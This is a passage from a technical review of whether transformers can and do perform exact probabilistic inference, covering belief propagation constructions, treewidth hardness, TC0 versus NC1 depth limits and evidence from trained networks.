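where m₀ and m₁ are the fetched beliefs, logit p = log(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of p, and the sigmoid function σ turns log-odds back into a probability. A missing neighbour counts as 0.5, which has log-odds of zero and changes nothing. Because the tokens contain the addresses, the same weights can serve graphs of different shapes.

The construction as printed needs some repairs. The heads write the fetched beliefs into coordinates that already hold a table entry and the node type, so the token needs more coordinates. The attention score is the product of two stored indices, so it is highest for the largest index rather than the matching one. With nodes at 0, 0.5 and 1, a query for 0.5 gives scores of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and the head attends most to the node at 1. Storing the square of each index as well allows the score 2 · query · key − key², which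 is highest at the match. For 100 nodes, these scores must be multiplied by about 52,000 to put 99% of the attention on the right node. Writing the indices in binary would need far smaller weights.

The formula adds up independent evidence about a single statement, so it doesn't suit the paper's own example, in which Jack and Jill date if each likes the other. When the two probabilities of liking are 0.8 and 0.4, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that they date. If dating requires both to like each other, the probability can't be above 0.4.

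For factors with more than two inputs, Coppola splits an AND of k inputs into two-input ANDs, and a sum of k log-odds into sums of two. This multiplies the number of layers by log₂ k, rounded up, so eight inputs need three times as many layers, still with two heads. Splitting works for these two operations but not for an arbitrary table. Even a two-input AND, z = x AND y, connects three variables, and no set of two-variable tables can express it. Such tables would have to allow x = 1 with z = 0, y = 1 with z = 0, and x = 1 with y = 1, because each pair occurs in some valid case. Together they would allow x = y = 1 with z = 0, which is invalid for AND.

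### The printed update on a chain of three variables

In a chain A–B–C of yes-or-no variables, the only evidence is about A and makes it true with probability 0.9. Both pairwise tables give weight 0.8 to equal values and 0.2 to different ones. With A held at 0.9 and B and C starting at 0.5, the printed update gives the following beliefs.

| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.740 | 0.644 |
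| Correct answer if both tables favour different values | 0.260 | 0.644 |
| Printed update, round 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Printed update, round 2 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Printed update, round 3 | 0.988 | 0.900 |
| Printed update, round 5 | 0.999 | 0.988 |

The printed update fails in two ways. First, it gives the same numbers whichever tables the graph has, because no table entry appears in the formula. Second, the beliefs keep rising after round 2, even though evidence from A has already reached the whole chain. B passes A's evidence to C, then receives it back from C and counts it again. Giving the factors their own tokens delays this double counting by a round but doesn't stop it.

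The paper also has a more general update that multiplies each log-odds by a learned weight, but this can't replace the tables either. The first table turns a belief of 0.9 in one variable into 0.74 in its neighbour, which multiplies the log-odds by 0.48, and it turns 0.6 into 0.56, which multiplies them by 0.59. No single weight does both. The weights are also part of the network, so they can't change with the input as the tables do.

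### One token per message

The plan works if each token stands for a message instead of a variable. Suppose no variable has more than three neighbours. The message from u to v then depends on at most two incoming messages, because it leaves out the one from v, and two heads can fetch them. If the token also stores the table and the evidence about u, the feed-forward network can add the log-odds and apply the table. Writing m for the resulting probability that u is true, the new message has odds

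(f(1, 1) · m + f(0, 1) · (1 − m)) / (f(1, 0) · m + f(0, 0) · (1 − m)).

An ordinary feed-forward network can approximate this to any chosen accuracy if the table entries and log-odds stay within a fixed range. A tree with 100 variables needs 198 such tokens, two for each edge. Once the number of layers equals the diameter, one more layer can combine the messages arriving at each variable. A variable with more neighbours can be split into several copies, joined by tables that force them to be equal, but this requires extra layers.

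Two heads and one layer per round are therefore enough for trees of yes-or-no variables with two-variable factors. Garnier-Brun and colleagues needed only one head on their fixed tree. A later section discusses whether the number of layers has to match the diameter.

### What the Lean-checked theorems say

*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* reports proofs of its theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A Lean proof shows that a theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, but not that these match the usual meaning of the words. *The Math Is Haunted*, on overreacted, illustrates this by adding "2 = 3" as an axiom. Even if the paper's theorems are proved, readers still need to check what its definitions and axioms mean.

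If a round means the printed update, the theorem from the first section, that one pass equals one round, can be correct without being about the standard algorithm. The claim of exact answers on trees rests on that theorem, but the classical result for trees is about messages that use the tables and leave out what came from the recipient. That result doesn't carry over to the printed update, as the chain shows. The paper's "no hallucination" corollary adds nothing, because it defines hallucination as any output that differs from the true posterior.

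The theorem for arbitrary weights states that every sigmoid transformer, trained or random, performs belief propagation on an implicit graph. This graph has a variable for every position. The attention weights define its edges, and the feed-forward weights define its factors. Coppola calls the proof "definitional" because the two computations are the same by construction.

He also answers the objection that this makes the theorem trivial. He argues that nobody designed the transformer as belief propagation, so the theorem's content is the recognition that the two descriptions match. He points to three parts of the match: the sigmoid network computes exactly the required kind of factor, attention gathers the neighbours' beliefs, and the residual connections ensure that all the inputs are present before the update.

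This is a fair defence of the theorem as a translation between two vocabularies, but the theorem doesn't show what a network has learned, because it holds equally for a network with random weights and an accurate one. The implicit graph may also be unrelated to the process that generated the data. Attention weights depend on the input and differ between layers, so a 12-layer network would typically run one round on each of 12 graphs rather than 12 rounds on one graph. The theorem also needs a feed-forward network that first takes the log-odds of its inputs, which standard ones don't do.

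The uniqueness theorem states that a network giving exact answers for all inputs must weight the two log-odds by exactly 1, add no constant, and use the construction's index-matching attention. The claim about the weights and constant follows from simple algebra, because if w₀x + w₁y + c equals x + y for all x and y, then w₀ = w₁ = 1 and c = 0. This rules out other weights within the three-parameter formula, but not other ways for a transformer to reach the same answer. The attention structure can't be literally unique, because swapping the two heads' roles leaves every output unchanged. The paper accepts that a network with ReLU units may reach the right answers through a different internal computation.

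### A test with two variables

For the training experiment, Coppola generated 20,000 random factor graphs, 18,000 for training and 2,000 for validation. Every graph had two variables and one factor between them, with table entries drawn uniformly from 0.05 to 1. The network was a standard encoder with ReLU units, two layers, two heads and 32 coordinates. Coppola reports about 5,000 parameters, but the attention weights alone would number about 8,400. After 50 passes through the data, the average error in the probabilities was 0.00075. The largest error in the paper's four examples was 0.0023.

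This is accurate, but the task is small. The probability that the first variable is true is

(f(1, 0) + f(1, 1)) / (f(0, 0) + f(0, 1) + f(1, 0) + f(1, 1)),

and the formula for the second variable is similar. The network has to learn two sums and a division. All the graphs have the same shape, so it never has to use an address from the input to decide which nodes to combine. There is also no third variable through which evidence could pass.

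The result suggests that training does not find the weights in the paper's proof, although the paper presents it as confirmation that training does. With no evidence, all beliefs start at 0.5, and the printed update leaves them there. The reported improvement of 99.3% implies a baseline error of about 0.107, roughly what always answering 0.5 would give. The trained network did far better, so it must have used the tables. A more informative test would train on trees of many shapes, then evaluate on trees with new shapes and larger diameters.

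### Evidence that goes around a loop

Adding a third table to the chain, between A and C, makes a triangle. Each table again gives 0.8 to equal values and 0.2 to different ones, and A again has evidence of 0.9. In standard belief propagation, each message leaves out what its recipient sent. This stops evidence from going straight back, but A's evidence can still travel to B, on to C and back to A. The messages converge, but they give a belief of 0.950 for A instead of the correct 0.900, and 0.855 for B instead of 0.816.

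Running this procedure on a graph with loops is called loopy belief propagation. Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (1999), in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, found that it gave surprisingly good approximations whenever it converged, even on graphs with many small loops. On some networks it instead oscillated between values that had little relation to the correct ones.

Coppola ran 500 trials on five small graphs with three to six variables and one or two loops. All converged, with average errors between 0.0004 and 0.0036. These trials used ordinary iterative belief propagation, not a transformer, and the accuracy implies that the code used the factor tables. The tables were mostly mild, with entries drawn from 0.1 to 1, and the graphs had few loops, so the results don't show what happens with strong factors or many interacting loops.

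A transformer layer also updates all messages simultaneously, which, according to *Knowledge representation and diagnostic inference using Bayesian networks in the medical discourse* (2019), leads to oscillation much more often than updating them one after another. A common remedy is damping, which averages each new message with the old one and is easy to build into a layer with residual connections. Damping can help the messages settle, but it doesn't make the values they settle on more accurate.

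A network can also learn to correct these errors. In *Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models by Graph Neural Networks*, Yoon, Liao and colleagues (2018) trained networks whose nodes exchange vectors along the edges of the input graph. The learned procedure was substantially more accurate than belief propagation on loopy graphs. It also worked on graphs that were larger than the training graphs or had different structures.

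### Why exact inference gets expensive

Variable elimination is exact on any graph. It removes one variable at a time by multiplying all the tables that mention it and summing over its values, which leaves a new table over its neighbours. Removing C from the triangle gives a table for A and B with weight 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 for equal values and 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for different ones. Multiplying by the existing A–B table gives 0.544 and 0.064, and B is true with probability

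(0.9 × 0.544 + 0.1 × 0.064) / 0.608 = 0.816,

which is the correct answer.

The difficulty is the size of the new tables. A table over w variables with q values each has q^w entries, and w depends on the order of removal. Hamid and Braun (2026), in *On Probabilistic Inference Through Parametric Tensor Decomposition in Base Tensor Networks*, explain that a graph's treewidth is the largest w that occurs under the best order. Treewidth is 1 for a tree, 2 for a single loop and 30 for a 30-by-30 grid, where a table for yes-or-no variables would have about a billion entries. Even fairly sparse graphs can have a large treewidth. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) cites a result that random graphs above a certain ratio of edges to nodes almost surely have a treewidth proportional to their size.

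A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this much computation in general. If every table entry is 1 for a permitted combination and 0 for a forbidden one, Z is the number of assignments that satisfy all the constraints. Counting these assignments is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. Such counting problems form the class #P, and *A Structured View on Weighted Counting with Relations to Counting, Quantum Computation* (2017) shows that computing Z is as hard as any of them. A transformer whose size and number of passes grow only polynomially with the graph does a polynomial amount of arithmetic, so it could be exact on every graph only if that were enough to solve every problem in #P, which hardly anyone expects.

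Restricting the shape of the graph doesn't help unless the restriction also limits treewidth. Under two assumptions, one from complexity theory and one from graph theory, *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that no class of graphs with unbounded treewidth allows inference in time polynomial in the treewidth, even with binary variables. *New Limits of Treewidth-based tractability in Optimization* (2018) restates the result as saying that every such class has some hard tables, though other tables on the same graphs may be easy. *Hardness of parameter estimation in graphical models* (2014) shows that approximating the marginals to any chosen relative accuracy is also hard for one family of models with long-range dependence, under the standard assumption that NP differs from RP, a class of problems that efficient randomised algorithms can solve.

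### Eliminating variables one at a time

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *In-Context Graphical Inference*, accept this limit and train a transformer to approximate variable elimination. Their network has six layers and eight heads, and its attention scores depend partly on the distance between nodes in the graph. At each step, it takes the variable with the fewest neighbours, predicts the table that eliminating it would produce, and updates the graph. It then runs again on the smaller graph.

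The network predicts each new table in compressed form, as a product of small matrices, one for each variable in the table. With r-by-r matrices, this takes on the order of w · q · r² numbers instead of q^w. For 20 yes-or-no variables and r = 16, as in the paper, this is about 10,000 numbers instead of about a million. Not every table has an accurate compressed form of this size, so the method is an approximation.

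On graphs from a 2022 inference competition, the method had half the error of the best alternative.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Six-layer graph network, one pass | 0.150 |
| Loopy belief propagation | 0.077 |
| Best learned message-passing method | 0.041 |
| Step-by-step elimination | 0.020 |

The error here is the sum of the absolute differences over all values of a variable, so for a yes-or-no variable, an error of 0.020 means the probability is off by 0.01. For the larger graphs, the reference answers are estimates from random sampling.

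Cheng and colleagues report their largest gains on spin glasses, physics models with conflicting interactions on which loopy belief propagation often failed to converge. These results are harder to trust. They mention no external field for their lattice models, and without one, flipping every spin leaves the probability unchanged, so every exact marginal is 1/2 and nearly uniform answers should have almost no error. Yet one baseline, whose answers they describe as nearly uniform, gets an error of 0.385 on such a lattice. Either the description leaves out a field or the reference answers are wrong. For a second type of spin glass, in which every pair of variables interacts, they say an exact algorithm supplied the answers for up to 100 variables, but that would take tables with around 2⁹⁹ entries, far too many to store.

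The paper's guarantee also has a gap, because multiplying by another table and rescaling can magnify an error. The guarantee is that if every table adds up to one, the final error is at most the sum of the errors made at each step. Suppose a step produces (0.02, 0.98) instead of (0.01, 0.99), an error of 0.02 summed over both entries, and the remaining table for that variable is (0.99, 0.01). The answer is then about (0.67, 0.33) instead of (0.5, 0.5), an error of 0.34.

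The method also uses much more sequential computation than a single pass. Eliminating 500 variables means running the six-layer network about 500 times, or about 3,000 layers in sequence. Cheng and colleagues say they don't claim to fit a #P-hard computation into one forward pass. For graphs with more than 10,000 variables, they eliminate only some of the variables.

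## How few layers and heads could be enough

Trees avoid this problem because the arithmetic for exact inference on a tree grows only in proportion to the number of nodes. The constructions so far use at least one layer per level or per round of messages, or about log n layers on a chain, but none of these numbers is a proven minimum. On a tree of fixed size, one layer with one head is enough if it is wide and precise enough. As trees grow taller, a fixed number of layers probably can't give the right answer for every set of leaves, but this depends on an unproved assumption about circuits.

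### Distance doesn't set the number of layers

A tree's diameter does not by itself set a minimum number of layers, because attention can reach any position from the first layer on. For example, a chain of 100 variables has a diameter of 99, but the doubling method for hidden Markov models needs only seven layers.

Something similar works for other trees. Eliminating all the leaves of a tree, then every second variable in each run of variables with two neighbours, leaves a smaller tree with new tables and the same marginals for the remaining variables. More than half the variables in any tree have at most two neighbours, so each step eliminates at least a fixed fraction of them. The number of steps therefore grows with the logarithm of the tree's size, whatever its diameter, and the same number of steps in reverse recovers the marginals of the eliminated variables. A transformer given the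 tree in its input would also have to work out which variables to eliminate, which the two-head construction from the previous section doesn't do.

Results on graph search show the same effect of depth. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a transformer with D ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(D−3) steps ahead, or 129 steps with ten layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 2 log₂ n + 18 layers, with the logarithm rounded up, are enough to decide whether a path joins two nodes in an n-node graph. The construction also needs n³ padding symbols, about two million for 128 nodes.

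### Wider layers can replace deeper networks

The figures in this part and the next are derivations from the message rules, not published results.

A layer can climb several levels at once by looking up the answer. A branch of height s has 2^s leaves, so a table with one row for every possible pattern needs q^(2^s) rows. For q = 4 and a tree with 16 leaves:

| Levels climbed per layer | Symbols read | Patterns | Layers needed |
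|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 256 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 65,536 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.3 billion | 1 |

The same numbers apply when the messages are uncertain, because writing out the upward rule over s levels gives one product for every pattern. Covering two levels at once takes 256 products of four numbers, compared with 48 products of two numbers when going up one level at a time.

A feed-forward network can store such a table by turning each pattern into a single number and applying a piecewise linear function with about one bend per pattern. This needs roughly one hidden unit per row. The networks that Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained have 2,048 hidden units, which is more than enough for 256 rows but too few for 65,536. Two layers of that size are thus enough to find the root of a 16-leaf tree. This agrees with their finding that root classifiers with fewer than four layers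 reached optimal accuracy, although it doesn't show that the networks used a table.

Their one-layer classifier is harder to explain this way because it has about 600,000 weights, far too few to store 4.3 billion separate rows. It must have used regularities in the grammar, so the table gives only an upper bound on the width a network needs.

### One head can collect several symbols

To look up a pattern, the network has to bring several symbols to one position without losing their order. One head with unequal weights can do this, as in the construction for grammars of fixed depth. For four symbols, the weights can be in the ratio 1:2:4:8.

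Suppose four leaves have symbols 3, 1, 3 and 2, and each value vector has a 1 in the coordinate for its symbol and 0 elsewhere. The head's output is then

(2/15, 8/15, 5/15, 0).

The third coordinate is 5/15, and 5 can only be 1 + 4, so symbol 3 was at the first and third leaves. The other coordinates work the same way. Softmax produces these weights if the attention score rises by log 2, about 0.69, from each leaf to the next. In the second layer of a two-layer network, all the positions in a block hold the same symbol, so only the total weights of the four blocks need to be in the ratio 1:2:4:8.

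Each extra symbol requires one more bit of precision, and with 16 leaves the smallest weight is 1/65,535. The bfloat16 number format, which is common in training, keeps about eight significant bits, enough for the four symbols of a two-level lookup but not for all 16 leaves at once.

This trick works for known symbols but not for uncertain messages, because four arbitrary numbers can't be recovered from one weighted sum. The network would first have to round every message. With eight bits per entry, four messages would take 32 bits in each coordinate of the head's output.

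### Limits on the number of heads

*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that almost every yes-or-no function of m bits needs on the order of 2^m/m² heads in a single attention layer, however wide or precise the layer is. This is compatible with the one-head trick because the networks in the theorem only compare a weighted sum of the heads' outputs with a threshold, and have no feed-forward network to look up a pattern. The theorem also concerns almost all functions, and the function from leaves to root is far from typical, since a table of 16 pairs determines it when q = 4.

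*The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (2025) considers single-layer transformers in a more general setting. If a transformer has fewer heads than the target function's "intrinsic dimension", its number of parameters must grow exponentially with sequence length. The lookup table also grows exponentially, with qⁿ rows for n leaves.

Another kind of proof counts how many bits a layer can deliver to one position, which is roughly heads × width × bits per number. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) uses this to show that one layer can't compose two arbitrary functions on n elements if heads × (width + 1) × bits per number is below n log n. Ma and Sojoudi apply the idea to a graph with N nodes, given as a list of edges. One layer needs on the order of N² bits to find the only edge leaving a given node. Two layers can do a full depth-first search with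 about N log N bits each, because the first layer can copy each edge's source next to its target.

These bounds rule nothing out for a 16-leaf tree. With four possible symbols per leaf, the leaves contain only 32 bits, and one head with 128 coordinates of 16 bits can carry 2,048 bits. Larger trees are also easier than function composition in one respect, because a whole branch affects the rest of the tree only through a short message. Proving a strong bound for trees would require dividing the leaves in a way that cuts across branches, for instance with all the left children on one side and all the right children on the other.

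### TC0, NC1 and trees of every height

For any single tree, a few layers are enough if they can implement a large enough lookup table. It is harder to know whether a fixed number of layers is enough for trees of every height when the width grows at most polynomially with the number of leaves. Circuit complexity partly answers this question.

A circuit is a network of gates that turns input bits into an output bit, and its depth is the length of the longest path through it. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with threshold gates, which can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC1 contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows as log n, where n is the number of input bits, and whose AND and OR gates take only two inputs. TC0 lies inside NC1, and complexity theorists generally believe that TC0 is smaller.

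Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a constant number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if its numbers have on the order of log n bits. Roughly, this is because threshold gates can add n numbers in constant depth, and a function of c · log₂ n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a polynomial-size table can store it. Their 2025 paper extends the result to widths that grow as a power of n, and *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends it to far higher precision than any practical computer uses.

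Exact inference on some trees is as hard as any problem in NC1, even in a pair model with only two symbols, 0 and 1. Suppose a parent with symbol 0 always produces (1, 1), and a parent with symbol 1 produces (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0). Every parent is then the NAND of its children, which is 0 only when both are 1. Any circuit can be built from NAND gates, so we can turn any NC1 circuit into such a tree, where some leaves are fixed, the others are the inputs, and the root's symbol is the output. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could find the root's symbol for every set of leaves at every height, TC0 would equal NC1.

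Moitra and colleagues prove the same result for a model that looks much easier, with two symbols and b children per parent. Each child copies its parent's symbol with probability θ and otherwise takes a random one. Their proof uses b = 6 and θ = 0.9, and treats a node as "on" if symbol 1 is at least 95% likely given the leaves below it, and as "off" if symbol 1 is at most 5% likely.

The main step is to show that a parent is on whenever at least four of its six children are on. In the worst case, four children have probability 0.95 and the other two are certainly 0, which gives the parent a probability of 0.958. To build an OR gate, let two children follow the first input, two follow the second, and keep the last two on. Keeping the last two off gives an AND gate, and swapping 0 and 1 at all the leaves below a node gives a NOT gate. Stacking these gates turns any NC1 circuit into a tree.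 Deciding which root symbol is more likely is therefore as hard as any problem in NC1, even when one is clearly more likely. Moitra and colleagues note that this extends to any θ and b for which a tall tree with identical leaves still gives clear evidence about its root.

They also show that the problem is no harder than NC1. This isn't obvious, because rounding errors could build up from level to level. Their circuits avoid this by sampling symbols instead of passing rounded probabilities upwards. At each node, they sample a symbol for every child, guess which children copied the parent, and accept the sample only if those children all have the same symbol. Accepted samples have exactly the right probabilities. With six children and θ = 0.9, the proof allows about 23,000 attempts per node, so the circuits are far from practical.

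### Typical leaves and the Kesten-Stigum threshold

The model itself is very unlikely to generate leaves that encode a circuit. On typical leaves, the difficulty depends on how strongly the leaves still depend on the root's symbol. For the copying model, this is determined by bθ², which equals 1 at the Kesten-Stigum threshold. In models with more symbols, the eigenvalue of the parent-to-child table with the second-largest absolute value replaces θ.

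Above the threshold, counting how many leaves carry each symbol gives useful evidence about the root, however tall the tree. With b = 6 and θ = 0.9, bθ² is 4.86, and a bound in Moitra and colleagues' proof limits the error of a majority vote to 4.9%. A transformer can take this vote with one layer and one head that averages all the leaves.

Averaging is essential here. Moitra and colleagues prove, without relying on unproved assumptions, that constant-depth circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates can't maintain any advantage over guessing as the copying tree grows. Merrill and Sabharwal describe earlier results showing that transformers with "hard" attention, a restricted form, can compute only what such circuits can. At a fixed depth, these transformers therefore can't do what one averaging head can.

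A majority vote ignores where the leaves are, so it is less accurate than belief propagation. But Moitra and colleagues give TC0 circuits whose accuracy approaches the optimum as the tree grows, provided bθ² is above some constant. The circuits take a majority vote within each of at most log₂ n large branches, then look up the combination of votes in a table with at most n rows. For a tree with six children per parent and eight levels, which has 1.7 million leaves, six votes and a table with 64 rows are enough.

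A transformer could do this in two layers, using one head to average within branches and another to collect the votes in order. However, near-optimal accuracy is a weaker result than exact probabilities, and it is guaranteed only in the limit of tall trees. Moitra and colleagues conjecture that the method works down to the threshold.

Below the threshold, the leaf counts carry almost no information about the root of a tall tree. No other method does better when there are only two symbols, but with more symbols the arrangement of the leaves can still determine the root almost completely. Computing the root from that arrangement can be hard even for typical leaves. Moitra and colleagues construct a 16-symbol model in which belief propagation finds the root at least 99.9% of the time, but no TC0 circuit can keep any advantage over guessing unless TC0 equals NC1. Each parent in this model has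 60,000 children, so even a tree of height two has 3.6 billion leaves.

The pair model gives the same result with only two children per parent. Suppose the symbols are the 60 even permutations of five objects, and each parent is the permutation that results from applying its two children in order. Each parent then has 60 possible pairs of children, all equally likely. The root is the ordered product of all the leaves, which look like independent random draws. Moitra and colleagues show that TC0 circuits can't compute such products any better than guessing, again unless TC0 equals NC1.

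Masked prediction on this same tree is trivial if the root is uniform, because every symbol is equally likely at the hidden leaf. With an uneven prior on the root, the hidden leaf depends on the product of the other leaves. The depth a task needs can thus depend on which variable the network has to predict, as well as on the grammar.

### Low-degree functions and short messages

Another line of work measures difficulty by the degree of a function. A function has degree m if it is a sum of terms that each depend on at most m leaves. Counting leaves has degree 1. *Low Degree Hardness for Broadcasting on Trees* (Huang and Mossel, 2024) proves that below the threshold, functions whose degree is at most a small multiple of log n have almost no correlation with the root. The result covers models in which each child depends separately on its parent. *Optimal Low Degree Hardness for Broadcasting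 on Trees* (Huang and Mossel, 2025) raises the limit on degree to n^c, for some positive constant c that depends on the model.

This gives a lower bound on depth without unproved assumptions, but only for networks built from polynomials. In a transformer without the softmax, each attention output is a sum of query × key × value products. If squares also replace the ReLUs, each layer multiplies the degree by at most six, so D layers reach a degree of at most 6^D. For the degree to exceed n^c, the number of layers has to grow in proportion to log n, and therefore to the height of the tree. The bound does not cover softmax or ReLU, which are not polynomials, and Huang and Mossel say that depth bounds for ReLU and majority gates remain "notoriously difficult".

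Precision can also limit the simple approach of passing messages up the tree. Jain, Koehler and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy-Memory Tradeoffs and Phase Transitions in Belief Propagation*, study the two-symbol copying model when each message can take only L different values. For any L, there is a range just above the threshold where belief propagation works but every method limited to L values does no better than guessing on very tall trees. The range shrinks as a power of L, so adding bits narrows it quickly. This limit would also apply to a transformer that passed fixed-precision messages up one level per layer, but not to circuits that use each leaf many times, such as those of Moitra and colleagues.

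### What the assumption implies about depth

If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed number of layers can give the right answer for all leaves and all heights on the hard trees above, even if the width grows as a power of n. But a transformer may still need fewer than ℓ layers, or even fewer than ℓ/10. On a tree with four symbols, climbing two levels at a time halves the number of layers, and the table has 256 rows at any height. So the argument doesn't rule out reducing the number of layers by any constant factor at a fixed width.

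If the width can grow with the tree, the number of layers can fall by more than a constant factor. A table with n rows covers patterns of log_q n symbols, which lets each layer climb about log₂ log_q n levels. With four symbols and a million leaves, each layer climbs three levels, so seven layers can replace 20. The assumption therefore implies that the number of layers must keep growing, but not that it must grow in proportion to ℓ.

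The assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ could also be wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, a major conjecture about algebraic circuits, in November 2026. But he mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long hard problems take to solve. Neither result settles whether TC0 equals NC1, and a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't either.

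Some results on depth need no such assumption, but they concern other tasks. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that with fixed precision, deeper transformers can solve problems that shallower ones can't, and finds that the theory closely predicts the depth trained networks need on those problems. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the bit-counting argument to decoders with several layers, on the task of composing a series of functions. A different conjecture does suggest that the required depth grows in proportion to log n. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformer layers to rounds of communication between machines with limited memory. Researchers conjecture that these machines need about log n rounds to decide connectivity in sparse graphs.

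All this matters little in practice for balanced trees. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their limits apply only to large enough inputs. At one layer per level, 32 layers are enough for a tree with 4.3 billion leaves.

### Trained networks on a hard product

Trained transformers may not use depth this efficiently. In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to multiply sequences of the same 60 permutations, predicting the running product at every position. The final product is the root in the pair model above. Merrill and Sabharwal measured the longest prefix on which each network stayed at least 95% accurate, and took the best of several training runs.

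With 512 coordinates, the number of layers needed was about 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8. By this formula, 12 layers can handle sequences of about 55 symbols, and 24 layers about 310. Doubling the length takes nearly five extra layers, whereas Garnier-Brun and colleagues' networks could manage with less than one layer per level on their four-symbol grammar. The tasks and architectures differ, but alphabet size may also help explain the gap, since the lookup estimate for climbing two levels at once is 256 patterns with an alphabet of four symbols and about 13 million with 60.

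Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 4 log₂ n + 5 layers, again with the logarithm rounded up, so the trained slope of 4.8 is fairly close to the construction's slope of 4. With 32 layers, the construction handles up to 64 symbols, not the 107 given in the paper, which ignores the rounding. It works for any fixed finite set of states, but they leave open whether it extends to products of matrices with arbitrary fractions as entries, which is closer to what filtering in a hidden Markov model requires.

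Extra width helped much less. With six layers, doubling the width added about seven symbols to the length a network could handle. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that width must grow exponentially with length. Their experiments fit this well, but they tested only four widths, from 128 to 1,024, and a power law would stay within about three symbols of the fitted line over that range. The theory requires only that width grow faster than any power of the length, and only if TC0 and NC1 differ.

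## From "a transformer can" to "this transformer does"

A construction shows what some set of weights can do, and training may find a different set. To say that a particular trained network runs belief propagation takes more evidence than a construction plus a close match in outputs. Five claims are worth keeping apart, in rough order of strength:

1. Weights exist with which a transformer of a given size carries out the algorithm.
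2. The trained network gives the same outputs as the algorithm.
3. The network's vectors contain the algorithm's intermediate quantities, such as messages.
4. Changing one of these quantities inside the network changes the output as the algorithm predicts.
5. The network's weights carry out the algorithm's steps.

| Case | 1. Weights exist | 2. Same outputs | 3. Quantities in the vectors | 4. Edits work as predicted | 5. Steps in the weights |
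|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tree, ℓ layers, one head | Yes, after repairs | Close, even on data from other trees | Ancestors' symbols | None reported | Averaged attention maps only |
| Inside-Outside | Yes, with 2n − 1 layers | No direct comparison | Good for short spans, weak for long ones | None reported | Loose match in attention distances |
| Grammars of fixed depth | For permitted words only | Close to the true probabilities | Parse symbols | None reported | Attention to phrase endings |
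| Hidden Markov filtering | Yes, with about log₂ n layers | Nearly exact at the training length | Belief states, in large language models | Mixed | None for the exact filter |
| Mess3, one layer | For an approximate update | Close, given enough heads | Approximate beliefs after attention | None reported | Good match in attention, feed-forward step unexplained |
| Graph given in the input | Yes on trees, after repairs | Two-variable graphs only | None reported | None reported | None reported |

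The best evidence about weights is for the Mess3 networks, whose algorithm is an approximation. The last two columns of the table have almost no entries for exact inference. Mohammadpour and Franke's common-cause networks support the fourth claim, but only for three variables. Cheng and colleagues' elimination method doesn't fit the table well, because the network never had to learn the order of the steps.

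The third claim doesn't guarantee the fourth, since replacing the vectors that held readable belief states in OLMo-2-1B did not steer its predictions.

### What existence proofs are good for

One set of working weights is enough to prove that an architecture can perform a task. Garnier-Brun and colleagues construct such weights for exact inference on a binary tree of depth ℓ, using a single-head encoder with ℓ layers. They acknowledge that this encoder might seem too small. Belief propagation takes 2ℓ rounds on the tree, so with 16 leaves the encoder has four layers to do the work of eight rounds. A failed training run doesn't prove that an architecture is too small, because the optimiser may have missed weights that work. When the seven-layer networks of Hu and colleagues could not track products of rotations beyond length 25, the doubling construction was a good reason to suspect the optimiser.

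A construction also gives us something to look for in a trained network. If the network builds up the answer on the way to the root, then by layer t each leaf's vector must contain information about its ancestor t levels up. Garnier-Brun and colleagues point out that training on masked prediction does not require this, so finding the ancestors in that order is evidence that the network works this way. A more specific test would be to probe for the q-by-q table that links a leaf's symbol to its ancestor's. Ordinary two-pass belief propagation never computes this table, so the probe could help tell the two methods apart.

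Constructions also give an upper bound on how large a transformer needs to be, but that bound can be very high. The construction for Inside-Outside uses 49 layers for sentences of average length, while a trained three-layer model predicted masked words about as well as a twelve-layer one.

A construction's resemblance to a trained network is limited evidence about how that network works, because the resemblance may be deliberate. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* hard-codes attention heads that mirror patterns already observed in trained decoders, and gives each tree shape its own coordinates. It calls the result an existence proof "compatible with" the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as linear directions. This is true, but almost any construction with separate coordinates for everything would be compatible with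 that hypothesis.

### The same task can produce different algorithms

Modular addition, or addition on a clock face, is a well-known example. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that small networks trained on this task can learn either of two algorithms. Both place the numbers at points around a circle. The first adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates. The second takes the midpoint of the two points and works out the sum from its position. This fails when the points are opposite each other, because the midpoint is then always the centre, so the network needs several circles. Modest changes to the architecture or starting weights could determine which algorithm a network learned. A proof that a network can implement the first algorithm would have been correct, but it would not have described the networks that learned the second.

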